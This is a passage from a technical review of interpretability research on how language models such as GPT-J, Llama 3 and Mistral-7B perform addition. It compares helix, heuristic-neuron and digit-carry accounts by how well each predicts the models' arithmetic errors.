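Nine terms fitted to only 100 numbers might describe only those numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for this in three ways. They fitted the helix on 80% of the values of $a$ and patched with the remaining 20%, and it still beat the benchmark. They shuffled the numbers before fitting, and the resulting helix had no useful effect. They also fitted a single circle and line of period 100 without any number ending in 3, then placed 3, 13 and so on up to 93 in that space. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. So the structure extends to two-digit numbers left out of the fit.

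None of this shows where GPT-J's errors arise. A held-out operand such as 59 comes first in 100 sums and has the same place on the helix in all of them, though GPT-J may get some right and others wrong. The sums differ in how the model combines 59 with the other operand and reads out the result.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B gives grounds to expect correct answers on unseen sums, to the extent that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. This condition is important because GPT-J fails on 1,950 sums whose operands all come from the range where the helix fits well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't check whether the circuit was working normally on those sums.

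GPT-J's representation of numbers also seems to change at 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included three-digit numbers, position along the main direction jumped sharply there instead of continuing in a straight line. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and kept to operands below 100. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, so sums such as 140+150 would have been a natural next test. Without a helix for such operands, the account doesn't explain how the model adds them or predict where it fails.

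Of the 10,000 sums, 4,950 have answers above 99, which complicate the readout. On the circle of period 100, 37 and 137 share a point, so only the line separates them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons late in the model raise and lower the logits with a period of about 200, and suggest that these neurons may separate two-digit answers from three-digit ones. If so, the readout uses a period that the four-period formula leaves out.

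### Adding along a straight line

Adding lengths along GPT-J's nearly straight number line is much less accurate than GPT-J's own addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's states for 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (a perfect fit would be 1). They then added the positions of two operands and counted the result as correct if the right answer had the position nearest to it. For sums below 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was correct more than 80% of the time.

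A rough calculation shows why a line that fits the numbers so well still gives poor sums. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29. If the unexplained 0.3% of the variance is scatter around the line, each number is typically about 1.6 from its ideal position. A sum involves three of these errors, one for each operand and one for the answer. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they typically combine to about 2.7, and the sum is within half a unit of the correct answer only about 14% of the time, close to what Kantamneni and Tegmark measured.

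If a circle of period 10 always supplied the correct last digit, a miss of up to 5 would not change the answer, as in the toy case. The same scatter of 2.7 would then give the right answer about 93% of the time, and every wrong answer would be off by a multiple of ten. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's conjecture that the circles act as an error-correcting code. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and it tests only one simple way of adding along a line, using states from the first layer. The comparison gives a reason for a model to use circles, but it isn't evidence that GPT-J adds by the Clock algorithm.

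### Ten too low and ten too high

Kantamneni and Tegmark prompt GPT-J to output only a number, and it does so in more than half of its 1,950 failures. Of those wrong numbers, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high, so 73.6% are off by exactly ten. Zhou and colleagues reported 93% for GPT-J, but they used different prompts and also counted errors of twenty, thirty and so on.

These percentages exclude failures in which GPT-J didn't give a number. Such failures could be almost as common as wrong numbers, so misses of exactly ten might make up as little as 37% of all 1,950 failures. Neither the helix nor the Clock algorithm explains why a model told to output a number outputs something else. Anyone testing predictions of where GPT-J fails would have to exclude those replies or predict them too.

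Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for the off-by-ten errors. GPT-J might fail to carry when it builds the helix for $a+b$, or it might build the helix correctly but make an error when converting it to logits.

### The dropped-carry test

If GPT-J dropped carries, its answers should be ten too low on sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if two properties were unrelated. At the usual 5% threshold, these sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were ten too low than among the rest. They say this falsifies the carry explanation.

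That is too strong, because a non-significant result can also mean that an effect was too small to detect. Suppose GPT-J gave 1,000 wrong numbers, 457 of them ten too low. About 45% of all sums carry from the units column. If dropped carries caused half of the 457 errors, about 73% of the 457 would involve a carry, and the test would almost certainly detect the difference. If they caused a tenth, the figure would be about 51%, and a comparison with the other 543 wrong numbers would miss the difference more often than not. The result is therefore good evidence that dropped carries aren't the main cause, but they could still be a minor one.

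The test may also have put some sums in the wrong group. Kantamneni and Tegmark first say that a dropped carry needs last digits that sum to ten or more, but they then describe the test as counting sums of more than ten. Of the 45 pairs of last digits that produce a carry, nine sum to exactly ten, such as 4 and 6. If the test misclassified these pairs, it would have missed the cases where a dropped carry is most likely. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that a large share of models' mistakes on long sums are either misaligned digits or close carry failures, in which the model omits a carry when a column sums to ten or adds one when it sums to nine. These results come from other models and longer numbers, but they suggest that carries fail most often at the threshold.

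The direction of the errors is stronger evidence than the test. A dropped carry always makes the answer too low, so it can't account for the 27.9% of wrong numbers that are ten too high. Mistakenly adding a carry could produce those errors, which should then fall mostly on sums with small last digits, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only the answers that were too low.

### The readout explanation

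After setting aside carries, Kantamneni and Tegmark used the logit lens to see which answers are raised by each of the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the neurons' direct effect on the logits. Most of these neurons raise and lower answers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the wave that the neuron reads from the helix. GPT-J's final logits over the possible answers, 0 to 198, also repeat, most often with a period of 10, so an answer ten above or below the right one gets a high logit too. A straight line fitted through the logits nearly always falls as the answers get larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark say this preference for small answers explains why GPT-J's answers are more often ten too low than ten too high, and why it usually fails on large operands.

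The explanation best accounts for the type of error GPT-J makes. Periodic logits make misses of ten likely, and a downward slope makes an answer ten too low likelier than one ten too high. But both features appear across the whole set of sums, including the 80.5% that GPT-J gets right, so they can't by themselves explain why it gets some sums wrong and others right.

The slope also doesn't obviously make errors more likely on large sums. If the logits fall by $s$ for each step up the number line, the answer ten below the right one gains $10s$ over it, whether the right answer is 40 or 170. A larger sum has more numbers below it, but most wrong answers are only ten away. For the slope to explain the failures on large operands, it would have to get steeper as the operands grow, or the right answer's lead over its neighbours would have to shrink. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report testing either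 possibility.

A slope also doesn't produce answers that are too high, which require something that varies from one sum to the next, such as an unreliable estimate of size. Suppose GPT-J always gets the last digit right and picks the number with that digit that is closest to a rough estimate of the total. If the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3 and is on average less than half a unit too low, misses of ten occur in the proportions that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. This holds whether GPT-J gave 975 wrong numbers or 1,950. A standard deviation of 3 is close to the 2.7 estimated above for adding along the line, though this could be a coincidence.

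The size estimate could be unreliable because the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 put the sum at the wrong point on the line or on the circle of period 100, or because later layers misread a correct position. In both cases the last digit would be correct but the answer would be off by ten. Rejecting the carry explanation therefore doesn't show that the readout causes the error, because the helix can be wrong for other reasons.

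Checking the helix on failed sums would help to separate errors in building it from errors in reading it out. If GPT-J answers 85 instead of 95, a researcher could read the number that the state encodes after layer 18. A number near 85 would mean the helix was built wrong, and one near 95 would mean it was read out wrong. Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind on calendar questions that Llama 3.1 8B gets wrong, such as "what is twenty months after October?". They copied the internal state from these questions into ordinary sums, and in 63% of cases the model output the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for GPT-J's sums.

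The readout explanation also stays at grade (a), because Kantamneni and Tegmark derived it from the same 10,000 sums in which they counted the errors. They did not list the operand pairs it predicts GPT-J will get wrong, so nobody can compare its precision and recall with those of the simple rule about large sums.

They already had the means for a fairer test. Pythia-6.9B gets 77.2% of the same sums right, which leaves about 2,280 errors, but the error analysis covers only GPT-J. They could have measured the slope of Pythia's logits on half of the sums and then predicted how often its errors on the other half would be ten too low. The explanation also implies that, within GPT-J, the steeper the slope on a given sum, the more often an error of ten should be too low rather than too high. Both checks would have tested the type of error, but predicting which sums go wrong would require a number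 computed for each sum before seeing the answer.

### Errors that newer models make

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Shape of Addition* that abstract shapes "rarely map directly to concrete failure modes", and they propose a geometric account that ties each error to how close a column is to a carry. Their account comes from a model that reads and writes single digits and has to estimate each carry as a separate quantity. GPT-J produces 95 as one token, so the helix account of GPT-J describes a different computation, in which carries may hardly matter.

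Researchers have also used the helix to explain errors in newer models, with mixed results. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, and they link this to Fourier features and the helix. They haven't yet looked inside the model to check.

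By contrast, GPT-J's typical addition error, a miss of exactly ten, changes whether the tens digit is odd or even. When it answers 85 instead of 95, for example, the tens digit changes from 9 to 8. Both patterns can be consistent with circular number codes. GPT-J's circle of period 2 encodes whether the whole number is odd or even, which depends only on the last digit. Qwen3.5-2B handles each digit as its own token, so a circle of period 2 could preserve whether each digit is odd or even.

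The explanation based on digit tokens and a circle of period 2 was made after the fact, and it mostly fails to predict the errors of other models with digit tokens. Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that also reads single digits, got the parity of the tens digit right in only 44.0% of its errors, which is what chance would give. Bolton and colleagues point out that Gemma solved only 28.8% of the problems, so it may have been close to guessing on the larger ones. Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than the larger Qwen model, at 60.8% against 56.4%, yet it showed the effect more weakly, at 69.5%.

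## Bags of heuristic neurons and the problems they get wrong

Zhou and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both describe a single method that a model applies to every sum. Nikankin and colleagues (October 2024, published at ICLR 2025) argue instead that a model relies on a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure or memory of individual sums. These heuristics are thousands of MLP neurons that each fire for a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors can be predicted from how well its heuristics cover each problem, since partial rules could easily cover some problems better than others, and found that they cannot.

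### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studies Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reports most of its results for Llama 3 8B. The prompts are bare problems such as "226-68=", without worked examples. They cover all four operations, with operands from 0 to 300. To find the important components for each operation, the paper uses 100 problems that the model answers correctly, then checks the result on another 100.

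To find those components, they patched in the output of one MLP layer or attention head from an unrelated problem, such as "21+17=", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers moved:

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

Here $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other problem (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, $E$ is 3.

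Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B depends on most of the model's MLPs but very few of its attention heads. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, and multiplication needed 20. Three heads serve all four operations, and each copies one item (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the final position. The first MLP processes the operands before this copying. One of its neurons, for example, responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and another responds to numbers that end in 8.

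Nikankin and colleagues then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. For the whole model, $M$, $NL$ is 1 because the test uses only problems the model solves. $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's output replaced by its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

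A circuit can score 0.96 without getting 96% of the problems right. Suppose $NL(\varnothing)$ is 0.3 and $NL(c)$ is 0.972, which gives a faithfulness of 0.96. If the ratio were 0.972 on every problem, some other answer would always have a slightly higher logit, and the circuit would get every problem wrong. If the ratio were 1 on most problems and much lower on a few, the circuit would get most of them right. The measure is reasonable for finding the parts that produce correct answers, but it obscures the small logit differences that errors depend on.

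Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness in the middle and late layers. That is about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. The sets for different operations overlap only partly, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed each operation separately.

### Sorting neurons into rules

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" describes each neuron by two patterns. The neuron's input weights determine which problems make it fire, and its output weights determine which tokens it promotes. Some neurons, called direct heuristics, fire for a pattern in the answer and promote answers with that pattern. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Indirect heuristics respond to a single operand and mostly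 pass information to later layers.

After looking at many activation patterns by eye, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in an interval | subtraction answers from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the answer leaves a given remainder | subtraction answers divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | the digits match a template | addition answers with 6 as the tens digit |
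| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | a subtraction neuron that raises "0" |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then compared every neuron with every rule:

1. Record the neuron's activation on all problems for one operation.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the right answer.
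3. Count the problems that the rule covers, and call this number $k$.
4. Take the neuron's $k$ strongest problems and find the share of them that the rule covers.
5. Label the neuron with the rule if that share is above 0.6.

This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the rest.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold by judging false matches and missed matches by hand, because they had no known correct labels to calibrate against. At that threshold, a neuron can keep its label even if nearly 40% of the problems its rule covers are not among those that activate it most strongly. The algorithm also has many rules to try, including 83 possible remainders for the answer alone. The 91% figure would be more informative if the paper also gave the share of unimportant neurons that match some rule.

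Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same procedure and threshold to Llama 3 8B and kept only neurons that also matter when the same problems are written as code or in words. On plain sums, the most common labels described the answer, with 808 for its digit pattern, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range. Labels for a single operand were rarer, with 222 for its digits and 167 for its range. A neuron can have several labels, so it may be counted more than once.

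### What the rules leave open for 226−68

Nikankin and colleagues use 226−68=158 as their running example, and Llama 3 8B gets it right. To illustrate how a bag of rules could produce a wrong answer, suppose three rules are at work: the answer lies between 150 and 180, it is even, and it ends in 8. This illustration is hypothetical, not one of their findings.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Rules matched |
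|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 178 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 159 | yes | no | no | 1 |

The rules narrow the numbers from 0 to 999 to three candidates, but they can't distinguish 158 from 168. Other rules on the list could, such as a pattern rule for a tens digit of 5, a range rule for 150 to 160, or a rule for the remainder after division by 3, which is 2 for 158 and 0 for 168. Under this account, the model is likely to answer 168 when the neurons for such rules respond weakly or not at all and the others work normally.

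Neurons don't vote equally, so the real calculation is a weighted sum. If $a_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires on this problem and $w_i(n)$ is the logit its output weights give to the number $n$, the neurons' total support for $n$ is

$$S(n)=\sum_i a_i\,w_i(n)$$

The neurons favour a wrong answer when some other number has a higher $S$ than 158.

A bag of heuristics therefore explains errors of ten as naturally as Fourier features do, but its predictions are less specific. The short waves imply that errors will be multiples of ten. A bag can contain almost any rule, so one could attribute an answer of 159 to weak parity neurons and an answer of 258 to weak range neurons. Nikankin and colleagues don't predict an error type, and they don't report how the wrong answers differ from the right ones.

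### Removing the rules

They did predict the effects of damaging the model. In one experiment, they silenced all the neurons labeled with a given heuristic, one heuristic at a time. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model had solved. If the labels are right, accuracy should fall more on the problems that fit.

Accuracy on the matching problems did fall on average, by 29 percentage points from 95%. The heuristics therefore predict where errors occur, but only loosely, and the researchers caused these errors themselves. Someone who predicted that every matching problem would fail would have been right about a third of the time. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solved most of them. Some neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, and each problem draws on several rules, so the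 remaining rules can still produce the right answer.

The second experiment started from the problem instead of the heuristic. For each problem, the researchers listed the heuristics that its operands and correct answer should trigger, silenced the neurons that best matched those heuristics, and checked whether the answer changed. As a control, they silenced the same number of neurons from heuristics that the problem shouldn't trigger. Silencing the matched neurons reduced accuracy far more than the control in all four models, with the clearest effect in Llama 3 70B. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

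These results are good evidence that the labels describe when neurons fire and that the neurons push towards the right answer. They are less impressive as predictions. A neuron that doesn't fire on a problem adds almost nothing to the answer, so removing it should do little harm there, whatever its rule is. The labels also come from activations on every problem in the 0 to 300 range, including those in both experiments, so neither experiment tested the labels on new problems.

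### Fifty failures and fifty successes

Intact models also make errors, and some make many. On problems with operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. GPT-J correctly answers only 23% of the additions, compared with 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used operands below 100 and a prompt that included instructions.

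Nikankin and colleagues examined natural failures in Llama 3 8B, using 50 problems that it solved and 50 that it didn't. They considered two explanations:

- **Too few heuristics.** A failed problem might match too few neurons.
- **Weak heuristics.** A failed problem might match enough neurons, but these might not fire when they should, or might give the right answer too low a logit.

The first explanation predicts that the model fails on problems with few matching neurons, but the failed problems had more matching neurons on average than the solved ones. Once the neurons are labeled, a researcher can count the matches for a problem such as 226−68 from its operands and answer, without running the model again. These counts could be used to predict failures for every pair of operands, but a rule that marks problems with high counts as likely failures would come from the same 100 problems and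 would need a test on new ones.

The threshold of 0.6 may be part of the reason. The count includes a neuron wherever its rule applies, although the neuron may be inactive on a large share of those problems. If the failures occur on the problems where neurons are inactive, the count can't identify them.

To test the second explanation, Nikankin and colleagues summed the contributions of all the heuristic neurons to the logit of the right answer, which is $S(158)$ in the example. The sum was slightly higher on average for the solved problems. They conclude that the main cause of failure is weak support for the right answer, not a shortage of heuristics.

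A slight difference in average support between solved and failed problems barely helps predict whether the model will get a particular problem right. If support followed a bell curve in both groups, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen solved problem would have more support than a randomly chosen failed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Llama 3 8B gets about 300 of 10,000 additions wrong. Under the same assumptions, flagging every addition with less support than 90% of the solved problems would catch 49 of those errors but also flag 970 correct answers. About 5% of the flagged additions would be errors, compared with 3% if additions were flagged at random. With only 50 problems in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, so it is also uncertain whether a small difference exists at all.

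The test also uses only $S(158)$, the support for the right answer, but whether the model answers 158 depends on its lead over the strongest alternative. If 158 has a support of 10, it leads when 168 has 9 but not when 168 has 11. A failed problem could therefore have more support for the right answer than most solved ones. Comparing $S(158)$ with the highest support for any other number would have tested the account more directly.

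Neither measure can predict a failure from the operands alone, because the activations $a_i$ are known only after the model has processed the problem. Using $S(158)$ also requires knowing that 158 is the right answer, and someone who has both can simply check the model's output. The measure may still help explain an error after it occurs.

A researcher could forecast the model's errors by replacing each neuron with its rule. The neuron would fire at a fixed strength whenever the rule applies, and the sum $S(n)$ would then give a predicted answer for every pair of operands without running the model again. Comparing the predicted failures with the real ones on problems left out of the labelling would give the forecast's precision and recall. Nikankin and colleagues report no such test. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close when they put fitted waves into GPT-J's neurons, but they measured only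 how often this simplified model was right, not whether it failed on the same sums as GPT-J.

Later work gives some support to the idea that the neurons are present but active in the wrong way. When Llama 3 8B solved one wording of a problem but failed on another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of heuristic neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, the copied activations probably carry the right answer, so the repair shows that these neurons can deliver an answer but doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run. The repair also requires running the model on both wordings and knowing which result was correct.

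### Rules or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models use no "robust" algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by combining their angles on circles. The two groups studied some of the same models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They describe different things, though their conclusions sound incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the inputs to the important neurons, which vary periodically with the operands and the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe when neurons fire and which answers they make more likely.

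A neuron that responds only to the peaks of a wave can behave like a rule. If the wave has period 10 and peaks at answers ending in 8, a neuron that fires only near the peaks matches the rule "the answer ends in 8". If the wave has period 100 and peaks at 65, a neuron that fires only when the wave is above 0.59 of its maximum fires for answers from 50 to 80, and also from 150 to 180 and from 250 to 280.

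Nikankin and colleagues label a neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B with the pattern "6 as the tens digit". The ten numbers it promotes most include 164, 363 and 963, and all ten end in 63 or 64. Both a digit template and a wave of period 100 with a narrow peak describe that list.

Evidence from Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues found that each group of their 28 addition neurons fires with a single period and also adds to the model's state along the directions that encode that period. One of the two parity neurons fires when one addend is even and the other is odd, and the second fires only when both are even. These two neurons can be described either as two modulo rules, as in the heuristics account, or as the period-2 part of a mechanism built from Fourier features, as Feucht and colleagues describe them.

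Some of the heuristics are harder to explain with the helix. The numbers 96 and 196 occupy the same point on each of its four circles (periods 2, 5, 10 and 100), yet only 96 is divisible by 8. The neuron for subtraction answers divisible by 8 must therefore use something beyond those circles. The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 is also hard to explain. Over the range from 0 to 300, a simple neuron that reads only the straight line and the wave of period 100 would always respond most strongly to a band at one end, not the one in the middle. A wave of period 200 could explain the neuron's behavior, and so could Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two readings.

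Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter for addition but call them "only a partial view", because models also use many other kinds of feature, as well as heuristics that build on the Fourier ones. The fitted waves in GPT-J lost about a quarter of the performance, which is consistent with this. Current evidence suggests that the heuristic neurons partly reflect periodic features, viewed at the level of individual neurons, and partly implement rules that the four periods don't explain. The share of such rules is unknown.

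Their other evidence against an algorithm doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from the Clock algorithm. They examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000 to 143,000 to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. At each stage, the neurons that remained in the final model supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and removing matched neurons greatly reduced accuracy throughout. This suggests that the same neurons matter from early on. But removing them would have the same effect if they carry out the Clock algorithm together.

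Nikankin and colleagues also contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the "theoretical robustness" of a genuine algorithm. But a network that follows an algorithm with imprecise quantities will make mistakes too, so neither Llama's 3% error rate on addition nor GPT-J's failures on about a fifth of two-digit sums rule out the Clock algorithm in those models.

The pattern of failures across operand pairs would be more informative. Failures caused by gaps in separate rules should follow the edges of particular neurons' ranges, while failures caused by a distorted circle should recur at regular intervals, such as every ten or every hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark plot accuracy for every pair of operands from 0 to 99 in three models, which provides part of the data for this comparison, but that range is too short to show a repeat every hundred.

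Baeumel and colleagues offer a third reading, in which models solve arithmetic "not merely through heuristics" but by working on each digit position separately. A neuron for answers with 6 as the tens digit would fit into their tens group. But their groups are much larger than the bag of heuristics. In Llama 3 8B, they assign 60.3% of the neurons in an average layer to some digit position for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons differently, by looking for activity that distinguishes one digit sum from another. A neuron can show such activity without having much effect on the answer.

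All the neuron-level evidence comes from models released between 2021 and 2024. The 2026 follow-up by Naganna and colleagues added only two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. *AI-rithmetic* covers later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it classifies the errors in their outputs and doesn't test for heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that tokenize numbers one digit at a time, since the methods people use on paper work on separate digits.

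## Digit-by-digit addition and the carries it misses

If a model adds each column of digits separately, it should be most prone to errors on carries, because a carry makes a column depend on the one to its right. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel and colleagues, August 2025) described groups of neurons for separate columns. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, February 2025) had already proposed a rule for how models guess carries. Unlike the helix and the bag of heuristics, this rule predicts which operand pairs models should get wrong.

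### A group of neurons for each column

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the two digits in one column. They gave each model 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, each after one solved example, and chose the numbers so that no column produced a carry. For the units column, they sorted the sums by their pair of units digits, so 347+231 and 157+431 both went into the class 7+1. They then computed a Fisher score for each neuron $i$ and column $d$:

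$$F_{i,d}=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of sums in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity within that class, and $\mu$ is its mean over all the sums. The score is high when activity differs a lot between digit pairs and little among sums that share a pair. A neuron that averages 2 on half of the classes and 0 on the other half, with a variance of 1 within each class, scores 1. A neuron that ignores the units digits would score about 0.06 by chance.

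Baeumel and colleagues assigned a neuron to a digit column's group if it was above a threshold for that column, and they tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0. At thresholds of 0.7 and above, the groups for units, tens and hundreds shared less than 2% of their neurons.

They tested the groups by swapping their activity between two sums with the same first operand, such as 123+456=579 and 123+562=685. Copying the units group's activity from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 579 to 575. In Llama 3 8B, the swap covered layers 15 to 24. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the expected number over 200 such pairs.

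| Model | Addition: units | Tens | Hundreds | Subtraction: units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Random changes to a three-digit number would rarely produce the expected number, so even the rates for Llama 3 70B show that the groups affect particular digits. But the rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of seven thresholds for each group and measured the rates on the same prompts they used to pick the threshold.

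The groups are also less separate than they appear in the 573 example. When the researchers swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, while that of the expected answer rose by 31. Another 11 points went to answers in which the tens digit also changed, and about 30 went to numbers that can't be formed by combining digits from the two sums.

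### Where the carry goes

Baeumel and colleagues then tested whether the units group also controls the carry. While the model processed 347+231=578, they replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 347+415=762, where 7+5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if the group controls both the digit and the carry, and 572 if it controls only the digit. The probability of the answer without the carry rose much more than that of the answer with it, and the same happened when they swapped the tens group's activity to produce a carry into the hundreds. They concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

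The choice of neurons may explain part of this result. None of the sums used to compute the Fisher scores involved a carry, so a neuron that fires only when the units digits add up to ten or more would not have fired and could not have scored high. The swap therefore shows that these groups don't pass on a carry, but it doesn't show where the model computes one.

If the column groups worked but the carry mechanism failed, 347+415 would come out as 752 instead of 762. A misplaced size estimate would also produce an error of ten, so this type of error can't show which mechanism failed. *Modular Arithmetic* doesn't predict which sums should fail, and its models solved at least 98.5% of the sums, leaving almost no failures to study.

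The paper's results suggest where Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token, may make errors. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, its hundreds group takes up 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer. Its tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and it has no units group. By this measure, the model would have no neurons at that point to represent a carry that starts in the units column.

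### Looking one column ahead

A model with single-digit tokens has to work out whether to carry before it writes the lower digits of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues examined how two such models do this, Mistral-7B (Mistral AI, 2023) and Gemma-7B (Google, 2024). They trained linear probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 others. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the model's state just before the model wrote the hundreds digit.

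The probes could read the hundreds digit well, and the tens digit much better than the units digit. Accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues took this to mean that the models don't use the units column at this stage, only the column next to the one they are writing.

They turned this into a rule for adding $k$ numbers. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the operands' digits in column $i$, with the units as column 0. The largest possible carry out of the units column is

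$$c_{\max}(k)=\left\lfloor\frac{9k}{10}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Under the rule, the carry into column $i$ is one of two values, each with probability one half:

$$c_i^{h}\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}+c_{\max}(k)}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

The digit written is the last digit of $t_i+c_i^h$. With two operands, $c_{\max}$ is 1, and the two values differ only when the digits in the next column add up to nine.

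- **147+293.** The tens digits add up to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the carry is certain whatever the units do. The hundreds digit is 1+2+1=4, which is right, since the sum is 440.
- **147+255.** The tens digits add up to 9. Rounding down 9/10 gives 0 and rounding down 10/10 gives 1, so the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 with equal probability. The right digit is 4, because 7+5 makes 12, and its carry passes through the tens column.

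If the model writes 3 for the second sum and then continues correctly, it answers 302 instead of 402. By this rule, the digit to the left of a column that sums to nine should be wrong by one.

The probes are weaker support for the rule than they may seem. To carry correctly in 147+255, the model needs only to detect whether the units digits add up to at least ten, not that the answer ends in 2. A probe that picks one of ten digits doesn't test for that simpler fact, and 24% accuracy is well above chance.

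### Five kinds of sum

Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Set | Pattern | Example | Carry under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no carry | 231+124 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | units carry, which stops at the tens | 236+125 | 0 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
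| 3 | units carry, which cascades through the tens | 246+155 | 0 or 1 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 4 | tens carry | 252+163 | 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | tens digits add up to nine, no carry | 256+142 | 0 or 1 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Across these 500 sums, all 52 of Mistral-7B's errors in the hundreds digit occur in sets 3 and 5, as do 33 of Gemma-7B's 35, giving the rule a recall of 100% and 94%, respectively. The researchers derived the rule from the probes before building the sums to test it, so it predicted where errors would occur, using only the operands.

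The rule's precision is much lower. Of the 200 sums it marks, Mistral-7B gets 26% wrong and Gemma-7B gets 16.5% wrong. Both models correctly answer most sums with a nine in the critical column.

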